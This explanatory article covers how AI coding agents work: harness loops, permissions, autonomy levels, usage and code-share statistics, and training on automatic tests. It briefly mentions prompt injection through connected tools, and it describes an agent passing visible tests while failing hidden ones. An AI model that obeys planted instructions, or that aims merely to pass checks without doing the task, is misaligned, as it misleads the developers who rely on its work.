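# AI agents that act on their own, and why software development is automated first

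## How a chat model becomes an agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a given goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with digital tools, such as running programs, editing files or searching the web. It often takes many steps in a row with little direction from a person. Since about 2023, the leading AI companies have built agents around the same language models that power their chatbots. This work has gone furthest in software development, where coding agents read and change a project's code, run tests and propose the changes to the people in charge of the project.

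A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, both as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers call each pass from input to output inference. The model keeps nothing between passes, so in a chat, a program sends it the whole conversation so far each time the user writes a new message, then shows the user the reply. The text that goes in on one pass is the context, and every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. A chat model can suggest why a program crashes, but someone else has to open the file and try the fix.

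### The harness and the loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the program around the model that executes its requests, returns the results to it and enforces permissions. The paper compares the source code of eleven harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code (the latter from a copy in circulation).

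The model still only produces text, but some of that text is now a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness lists the available tools in the context so that the model can call them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that the list in Codex includes a shell tool, which runs commands on the computer and takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. If the model outputs a request to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the file names to the context and calls the model again.

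The goal is also text, written in the user's request. The model receives this request along with a system prompt, a fixed block of instructions in which the harness's developers describe the model's role, tools and rules.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give the whole procedure as an algorithm and find the same core design in most popular coding agents. The version here adds a permission check and a limit on the length of the run:

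```
context ← system prompt + tool definitions + user's request
repeat
    if context is too long for the model: shorten it
    reply, calls ← model(context)
    add reply to context
    for each call in calls:
        if the permission rules allow it: result ← run the call
        otherwise: result ← "refused"
        add result to context
until calls is empty, or the run hits its limit on steps or cost
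show reply to the user
```

Most of the difficulty hides in three of these lines.

An agent's memory of its earlier steps is whatever the harness puts back in front of the model, and that text grows with every file and error message. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the context window fills up, the harness compacts the context, usually by having the model write a summary and continuing from the summary alone. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost this way. The harness could instead keep the full history and summarise it afresh on each pass, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that one 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes to generate with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

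They also tested how much a summary can lose. They gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses, while a standard data structure of the same size did far better. Long lists are hard to summarize, so the result shows a weakness of compaction but probably not how much is usually lost in a coding session.

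Permissions are the next difficulty. A harness can run a tool call immediately, ask the user first or refuse. It can also confine commands to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness with several independent layers of protection, including user approval, detection of dangerous commands and a cap on the number of iterations. Such protections may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Some actions also can't be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but it can't restore a remote database.

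How much an agent has to be limited by permission rules depends on its tools. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a simple banking agent with four fixed tools: read a balance, withdraw, deposit, and transfer. Each tool can contain its own checks against forbidden transactions. A coding agent writes and runs new scripts as it works. With an open shell, it can do almost anything the computer's user could do, so the sandbox and the permission rules have to restrain it.

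The loop normally ends when the model returns a reply without a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude Code stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, so by default the model that did the work also decides whether it is finished.

### A bug report, step by step

Suppose a developer at a small online shop tells a coding agent that checkout crashes with a KeyError when a customer record has no id, and that it should reject the order with a ValueError instead. The programming language Python raises a KeyError when a program looks up an entry that doesn't exist, and programmers use a ValueError to reject bad input. The session is invented, but the fault comes from a test task in Valente's *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026). Saying that the model "decides" something is shorthand for the model generating text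 that the harness treats as the next step.

1. The harness builds the context out of the system prompt, the tool definitions, the permission rules, the project's own instruction file and the bug report. The model has decided nothing yet.
2. The model decides to look for the code that creates orders and outputs a search request. The harness checks that the search stays inside the project folder, runs it and adds the matches, which lie in two files.
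3. The model decides to read both files. The harness returns their contents.
4. The model writes a four-line script that submits an order for a customer without an id. The harness runs the script in the sandbox and returns the error message, a KeyError. This reproduces the fault, and the same script can later show whether the fault has gone.
5. The model decides where the fix belongs and writes an edit that checks for the missing id. The harness saves a copy of the old file. Depending on the permission settings, it applies the edit straight away or shows it to the developer first.
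6. The model requests a run of the test suite, a set of small programs that check automatically whether the software behaves as specified. The harness runs it and returns the output: 49 tests pass and one fails. The failing test submits an order with no customer at all, and the new check crashes because it looks for an id inside a record that isn't there.
7. From this output the model infers that two checks stand in the wrong order. It swaps them, adds a test for the reported case and requests another run. The harness reports that all 51 tests pass.
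8. The model writes a description of the change and requests the commands that open a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that goes to review before anyone merges it. This step reaches a server outside the sandbox, so a cautious harness asks the developer for permission here.
9. The model outputs a short summary and no tool call. The harness ends the loop, and a person reviews the pull request.

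The real attempt went worse. Valente, a software engineering researcher in Brazil, built a small teaching agent called Ark, with a main loop of only 18 lines, and ran it with a small OpenAI model. On this task, Ark passed every visible test by handling the bad orders they covered, but it failed a hidden test because a customer without an id still caused a KeyError. In another task, Ark renamed a function but left one part of the program using the old name, and the visible tests still passed. It solved the other eight of the ten tasks. One run per task is too little evidence to conclude much about coding agents in general, but the two failures show that nothing in the loop can distinguish a correct program from one that merely passes the available tests.

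### History, 2022 to 2026

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the pattern that most coding agents still follow. They prompted a language model to write a thought, take an action, receive the result as an observation, and repeat. A thought adds text to the context but changes nothing in the outside world. To answer factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or give its answer with an action called "finish".

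On questions that need several facts, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for a method in which the model reasoned without looking anything up. In a sample that Yao and colleagues checked by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only method's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, which include getting stuck on the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of the other method's.

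It is doubtful that the interleaved thoughts explain ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in a text game about household tasks, models did as well or better when the guidance in their prompts was weaker or even irrelevant. This objection does not undermine the loop itself, in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again.

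In 2023 the Toolformer project studied how a model can learn when to call an outside program and how to use the result. That spring two open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, had OpenAI's models write their own task lists and work through them in a loop. Agents of that generation were weak. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, report that in the original study of WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the best agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and humans completed 78.24%. Laboratories have since also trained models on tasks with automatic checks.

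*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) then showed how much the harness can contribute. On 300 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% through an ordinary command line and 18% with commands made for a language model. These commands showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time, kept search results short and rejected edits that broke the syntax. Extra tools didn't always help. When a search command presented its matches one by one, the model tended to page through all of them, and the score fell to 12%, below the 15.7% it reached with no special search command.

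Newer models seem to need less of this help. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines with a single tool, has reported results in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. They caution that developers reported these figures themselves, for different models and at different dates. The large harnesses mostly add safety, error recovery, cost control and ways to attach extensions.

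Coding agents arrived as products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February, and in May GitHub introduced an agent that takes an assigned task and returns a pull request, as Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* recounts. Also in May, OpenAI launched a version of Codex that runs each task in its own sandbox on the company's servers.

Shared standards developed at the same time. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in late 2024, gives tools a common format so that different harnesses can use them. Agent2Agent does something similar for tasks that one agent passes to another. By July 2026, eight of the eleven harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues supported the Model Context Protocol, and nine could load "skills", which are instruction files in a common format. Zhu and Cai caution that these protocols let systems work together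 but don't establish that delegating to them is safe. For example, a connected tool can return text containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Sub-agents and parallel agents

An agent can start another agent with a tool call. The main agent hands this sub-agent part of the job and waits for its report. In the shop example, a sub-agent could look for every place in the code that relies on the order check. A Claude Code sub-agent works in its own context window and returns only a summary, so the files it has read don't fill up the main agent's context. As with compaction, the drawback is that the main agent never sees what the summary leaves out.

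Parallel agents work at the same time, usually on separate tasks. Claude Code users can give each session its own copy of the project, so the agents don't overwrite one another's files. The developer then has several pull requests to review.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of thirteen coding agents, finds no dominant pattern for delegation. The systems differ in whether the model or the surrounding program decides when to delegate. The benefit of delegation is also in some dispute. Zhu and Cai point to comparisons with equal computing budgets, which raise the possibility that some gains attributed to teamwork come from more computation.

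### Degrees of autonomy

An agent that asks before every edit and an agent that works overnight may run on the same model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

| Level | Role of the user | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
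| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and makes the decisions. The agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and both do tasks. The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads. It consults the user about preferences and expertise, and the user can request changes. |
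| 4 | Approver | The agent decides nearly everything. It turns to the user for passwords, for obstacles it can't get past and for approval of consequential actions. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all decisions. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Graded scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remote-controlled undersea work. The car industry also has its own levels of driving automation.

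The scales differ in how they relate autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises as AI systems become more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate design decision. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy by the least help it needs to reach a set success rate, testing it first with no help and then with increasing amounts.

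Claude Code supports their view that the two can vary independently, because its users can change the permission mode with a keystroke while the model stays the same. Claude Code also shows that products don't fit neatly on the scale. In manual mode, it asks before each file edit and shell command, though it does the planning itself. In auto mode, the starting mode in recent versions, a program called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it labels as risky, without asking the user. That looks like level 5, except that the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent at any moment, which Feng and colleagues rule out at that level.

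Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on any single scale. They would separately assess how much authority an agent has, how long its goals and access persist, and how directly its actions reach live systems. Their objection matters most for judging danger. A level 4 agent working on a sandboxed copy of a project can do less damage than a level 2 agent with the passwords to a company's bank account. The five levels are still useful for describing who decides what.

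### Five meanings of "automated"

People who say that AI has automated software work may have any of five measures in mind.

The first measure is share of usage, which is how much of the activity on AI products goes to software or consists of tasks that users delegate entirely to the AI. It reflects what people attempt, so a developer who requests the same failed fix ten times adds ten requests to the total.

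The share of code written is the portion of new code that a model generated. Gradient Institute cites Anthropic's statement that its model wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production systems in a recent month, and rightly adds that the figure is self-reported by a company with an interest in promoting it. Even an exact figure would not show who decided what to build or who found the mistakes.

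Unaided completion means finishing a task acceptably with no human help between the request and the result. Whether a task counts as completed depends heavily on how "acceptably" is judged. Ark's two failures would have counted as successes if Valente had looked only at the visible tests.

Finished output is software that people can use. Gradient Institute distinguishes writing code from building software. Software also has to be secure, easy to maintain and compliant with the law, and someone has to be responsible when it fails. A company can therefore produce far more code without releasing much more software.

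Finally, "jobs replaced" refers to whether employers need fewer people for the work. This depends on the other four, on how much more software customers want once it becomes cheaper, and on what else developers do at work.

The shop's bug report shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the model wrote every line of the fix, but the developer had to point out that the two checks were in the wrong order, and the pull request then sat unreviewed for three weeks. The share of code written by AI is 100%, but unaided completion is zero, customers have gone three weeks without the fix, and the developer still has a job.

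## How far the shift has gone and where software stands in it

### From conversation to delegation

People increasingly hand AI systems whole tasks that they used to work through in conversation. Some of the best evidence comes from the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or an article. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat product and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

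Anthropic also rated sessions from 1 to 5 for how much people left to Claude's judgement. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when both products ran on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-sized models, so the choice of model explains only part of the gap.

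This compares products over a single period, and people who open Claude Code may already prefer to delegate. There is also some evidence of change over time. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

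Anthropic is an extreme case. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents there first worked more hours than employees in March 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that employees directed interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

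### Length of runs and approval of actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public study of how much freedom users give agents. It draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude, and on data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions.

The study measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the user base doubled. Agents do sometimes work alone for an hour, but this was very rare in interactive use that winter.

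The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so Anthropic infers that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Run length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. It also differs from the time horizons in a later section, which measure how long a task would take a skilled person.

Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of Claude Code sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the trend could arise because people who dislike the tool rarely reach 750 sessions. The figures also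 predate auto mode becoming the default, so manual approval has probably become less common since then, regardless of what users think of it.

### Software's share of use

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls in the API sample. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

That is a very large lead, but counting tool calls inflates it. If a coding task takes 40 tool calls and a customer-service request takes four, equal numbers of tool calls would mean ten customer-service requests for every coding task. Anthropic acknowledges that its method overweights work with long chains of actions, such as repeated file edits. The sample also covers only one company's models, and Claude itself sorted the tool calls into fields. Some of the calls came from tests rather than real work.

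The Economic Index counts tasks instead and still finds software overrepresented. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but 4% of US employment. Anthropic matches each task to the occupation that usually performs it, so a shop owner who builds a website may count towards programming. The Index also includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, but it is a poor guide to workers in general because Anthropic left out infrequent users and only 12% of the sample were women.

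Coding's share of chat use is less clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was still the top use in February 2026, at 35%, though it was moving from the chat product to the API. But when Anthropic sorted chat and Cowork conversations by what they produced, code and technical work made up only about a sixth, while written deliverables and conversational answers each made up about a third. Both findings can be true, because a programmer who asks why a program crashes may get an explanation and no code.

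*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's closest counterpart, found that programming made up only 4.2% of messages, about the same as translation. The study covered consumer accounts up to mid-2025 and left out business accounts and the API, where much professional coding takes place. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, include an unusually large number of programmers. Software's lead in usage is therefore well established for agents on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't extend to everything people do with AI.

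### How much code the laboratories' models write

Google and Anthropic have both published the share of their own code that AI writes.

| Company | Period | Share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | More than 25% | New code that engineers then reviewed and accepted |
| Google | Fall 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval |
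| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged code |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the code base |

The rise is too steep to be explained by definitions alone, but the exact numbers are less reliable. Both companies sell coding agents and report their own figures. Anthropic's latest figure comes from its filing to sell shares on the stock market. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't give the share of code that goes into use without human edits. Anthropic warns in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% may come from the change in what Anthropic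 counted.

Developers at other companies report lower shares. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That isn't far below Google's 50% for fall 2025, although Sonar's definition is looser and its respondents were guessing. Nobody has measured the share across the industry.

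These percentages don't show how much direction people gave. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, a separate internal index found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it carried tasks from start to finish under supervision. Research involves more than code, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the share of code Claude writes, but the gap between them suggests that people still steer most of the work in which Claude writes the code.

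Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. The essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites a 2019 review of earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. At the low end of that range, a model that writes all of a developer's code takes over less than a tenth of the working day.

### Adoption in other companies

Most companies are far behind the laboratories. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings stayed at 37%.

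The US Census Bureau asks companies of all sizes whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. A company counts as a user even if its staff only draft emails with a chatbot, so the share running agents is presumably much smaller. The two surveys use different questions and cover different companies, so the 40% and the 22% can't be compared directly. Both show growth outside the technology industry, but it is much slower than the growth in the code shares.

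### Software compared with other exposed fields

Translation, customer support and office administration, like software development, consist largely of handling text on a computer. Software clearly leads them on only one of the five meanings of "automated" in the previous section, share of agent use, though it should lead on all five if it leads in automation generally. The case that it leads on growth in output is weaker.

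Software accounts for nearly half of agent tool calls on Anthropic's API, while customer service accounts for at most a few percent. Differences in what language models can do in principle don't explain a gap that large. An earlier estimate, which Anthropic compares with actual use, is that a language model could theoretically perform 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs.

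Software may well be behind other fields in the share of its output that machines produce. Web browsers translate foreign news pages without a human translator, and people used machine translation on a huge scale years before language models could write useful programs. Ranking the fields would require the machine's share of all translated text and of all answered support requests, counted the way Google counts code, but the laboratories' figures cover only code.

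Neither the Economic Index nor the API study measures how often an AI's work was good enough to use without help, so neither can settle whether software is ahead of other fields. The Economic Index measures how much an output leaves to Claude's judgement. Apps, websites and games score among the highest, and translations among the lowest. Translations score low because the original wording settles most of the choices, but Claude can still finish one after a single request. Anthropic uses "translate this document" as an example of automated use. Customer support doesn't obviously trail software either. In the API study, agents that sort customer-service requests are among the more autonomous, alongside agents that enter machine-learning models in data science competitions.

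The only direct comparison of finished output comes from inside Anthropic, and it covers legal and sales work rather than translation or support. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose 5.1-fold, contracts per legal employee 3.1-fold and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold. Software rose the most, but the units exaggerate its lead, because an engineer can split one change into five commits, whereas a closed deal is a finished result that someone has paid for. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Wilmers and colleagues themselves caution that more code is not necessarily better code.

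**Jobs replaced.** Software employment in the United States is still growing. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that it is growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. AI seems to affect hiring more than existing staff. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, although the company was still adding technical staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring.

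These findings don't show that software has lost more jobs to AI than translation, support or office work. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI contributed to the layoffs. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off across all employers. Employers have reasons to leave the box blank, so the record surely misses cases.

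## The first explanation: software can be checked by machine

In theory, language models could do nearly as large a share of office tasks as of programming tasks, yet agents do far more programming than office work. One explanation is that software work includes many checkable tasks, whose results a machine can check quickly, cheaply and fairly reliably. In the online shop's bug report, one run of the test suite showed that the first fix crashed on an order without a customer. A company that asks an agent for a sales pitch has no similar program to check the result.

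Automatic checks could help in two ways. AI companies can use them to grade huge numbers of practice attempts during training without human graders, and a trained agent can use them to find and fix its own mistakes during a job.

### The argument from verifiability

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that older software automates what programmers can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes his conclusion: "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". He reasons that a model can practise such tasks. In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) excerpts, Karpathy says practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same point, efficient, so that the model can make many attempts, and rewardable, with an automatic way to score each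 attempt.

Software fits this description well. A training program can restore a code project to its state before a bug fix, start hundreds of copies and run the same tests on every result. A salesperson can't restart a call with the same customer in this way, because the customer remembers the earlier calls.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of solving a problem with the effort of checking a solution. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. Wei notes that confirming that someone else's data-processing program works can also take as long as writing one. But once somebody has written test cases with good coverage, checking each further solution is quick.

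From this Wei derives "verifier's law", the claim that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

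Test suites usually run quickly and in parallel. They are weaker at measuring the quality of code. A pass or fail result also doesn't rank solutions, although Wei points out that averaging results over many problems produces a graded score.

"Law" is a strong word for his evidence, which is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. He also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Few such benchmarks are therefore available to show whether progress on them is slower.

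One of Karpathy's examples has a similar weakness. In a post that Willison quotes, he contrasts OpenAI's voice mode, which gets very simple questions wrong, with the company's best Codex model, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour. He gives verifiable rewards as one of two reasons for the strong progress in coding. But Willison points out that voice mode runs on a model from the GPT-4o era, so the example partly compares an old model with a new one.

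*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes what makes feedback in software unusual. The feedback is specific, since a compiler can report the kind of error and the line where it occurred. It is traceable, because version control records every change and the agent's log records every command. It is reproducible, because anyone with the same code, environment and tests can run the experiment again. Other kinds of work may offer one or two of these properties, but software routinely has all three. Zhou and colleagues add that reproducibility has limits, because some tests pass or fail at random and an update to an outside library can change the result of an identical fix.

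### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model first learns by predicting text, which teaches it to produce code that resembles what people have written. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check. In his review of 2025, Karpathy calls this the "de facto new major stage" of training (excerpted in Willison, 2025). For a coding agent, one round works as follows.

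1. The training program picks a task, such as a project with a missing feature and a written description of that feature. It starts several identical copies of the project.
2. The current model works on each copy through a harness. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A grading program runs tests that the model could not see during its work. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
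4. The training program compares each reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task. The resulting score is the attempt's advantage.
5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely in similar situations, and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

A common method for the fourth step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

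```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If all 8 attempts pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

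If only 1 of the 8 attempts passes, its advantage rises to +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. The method therefore pushes the model hardest towards whatever worked on a task it usually fails.

The formula also explains why the number of attempts matters. If a model has a 1% chance of passing a task, a group of 8 attempts contains at least one success about 8% of the time, and a group of 32 about 28% of the time. When success is too rare even for large groups, trainers can help the model. In a method called Agent-RLVR, agents retry failed tasks with hints, and the model learns from the resulting successes and failures. During evaluation, the agent works without hints.

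A weakness of this kind of training is that it gives a single reward for an attempt that may contain hundreds of steps. Basic GRPO gives every token in a passing attempt the same advantage, including tokens from a pointless search or an unnecessary edit. Zhou and colleagues note that a test result can't show which decision caused the outcome. Training therefore depends on useful steps appearing in passing attempts more often than useless ones.

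### Turning existing code into training tasks

Training of this kind needs thousands of tasks that come with tests, and these can be built from public code. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a pipeline that starts from pull requests linked to a reported problem. The pipeline separates each fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its state before the fix. It keeps a task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

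This works only where developers left suitable records. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, built tasks from source code alone. Most of them work at the phone and electronics maker Xiaomi, and AI agents did the construction work for them:

- An agent looks for a feature that a user or another program can call directly and that produces an observable result. It removes the core of that feature and keeps the original code as a reference solution.
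- It writes a description of the required inputs and behaviour, leaving the solver free to choose the internal design.
- It runs the original code on many inputs and turns the recorded results into tests. An agent then removes demands that the description doesn't justify, such as the exact wording of an error message.
- It deletes compiled files, cached copies and old tests that could give the answer away.
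- The pipeline runs the tests in six fresh environments. They must fail in the two without the feature and pass in the four with the reference solution.

Ye and colleagues then used agents to check the tasks. One agent searched for leaked solutions. Another attempted each task four times, and a reviewing agent looked for correct solutions that failed the tests and wrong ones that passed. Finally, a frontier model made several attempts at each task, and the researchers kept only tasks with both successes and failures. This last filter helps meet the formula's need for mixed results. It also removes some broken tasks, because a task that the model never solves may have a faulty test.

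The finished set contains 5,545 tasks from 3,185 code bases in 23 programming languages. Half the reference solutions change 142 lines or fewer. With 32 attempts per task, one pass through the set takes 177,440 attempts. A human grader who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 15 years of full-time work, so this training depends heavily on automatic checks.

Training on these tasks improved Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 on all five outside benchmarks that Ye and colleagues tried. On DeepSWE, a set of software repairs, its pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. On ProgramBench, where the model writes whole programs, the share of tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

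This is good evidence that training on automatic checks makes coding agents better, because it compares the same model before and after. It can't show that automatic checks explain why software is ahead of other fields, since all the tasks were software tasks. The benchmarks also rely on automatic checks, so the gains may not extend to qualities that tests miss, such as whether another developer can understand the code.

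### Correction while working

Checks also help an agent after training. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the agent corrects none of its mistakes, its chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Now suppose a check after every step catches 90% of the mistakes and allows one retry, which also works 95% of the time. A step succeeds if the first try works, or if the first try fails, the check catches the failure and the retry works:

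```
chance per step  = 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.99275
chance of 20     = 0.99275^20 ≈ 0.86
```

The agent now finishes 86% of jobs correctly, although the model is no better than before. With a check that catches only half the mistakes, the agent finishes 59% correctly.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one step's failure doesn't make another's more likely and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Real errors don't behave this way, because a model that has misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again on the retry. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps revising a patch when the real mistake was looking in the wrong file. If retries work only half the time, the 86% falls to about 57%. If the agent writes its own tests, the same misreading of the request can end up in both the work and the tests, so the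 tests may miss the error.

Dependence between steps can also make the calculation underestimate the unchecked agent. If mistakes cluster in a few hopeless jobs, the other jobs contain fewer of them, and the agent completes more than 36% of all jobs without a mistake. The benefit of checking is therefore probably smaller than the 50 percentage points in the example, though it can still be large.

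There is some evidence that agents make use of this. Ye and colleagues found that as the agent trained on the CodeMidas tasks, it explored the code more and tested its work in more varied ways. It also succeeded more often when it wrote its own checks. This correlation doesn't show that the checks helped, since tasks that are easy to test may also be easy to solve.

The quality of the feedback may matter as much as the model's ability. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that operates someone's account by looking at the screen. The coding agent gets an error message with a line number, while the general agent may change the wrong setting and still see a page that looks normal.

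### Tests only approximate what people want

*The Verification Horizon* reverses Wei's asymmetry. It argues that coding agents now produce complicated solutions easily, so reliably checking them has become the harder problem. The two positions are compatible because Wei is thinking of an existing test suite, while the Qwen team is asking whether the software does what its users want. People often can't state everything they want until they see a program that gets it wrong, and they can't write tests for requirements they haven't thought of.

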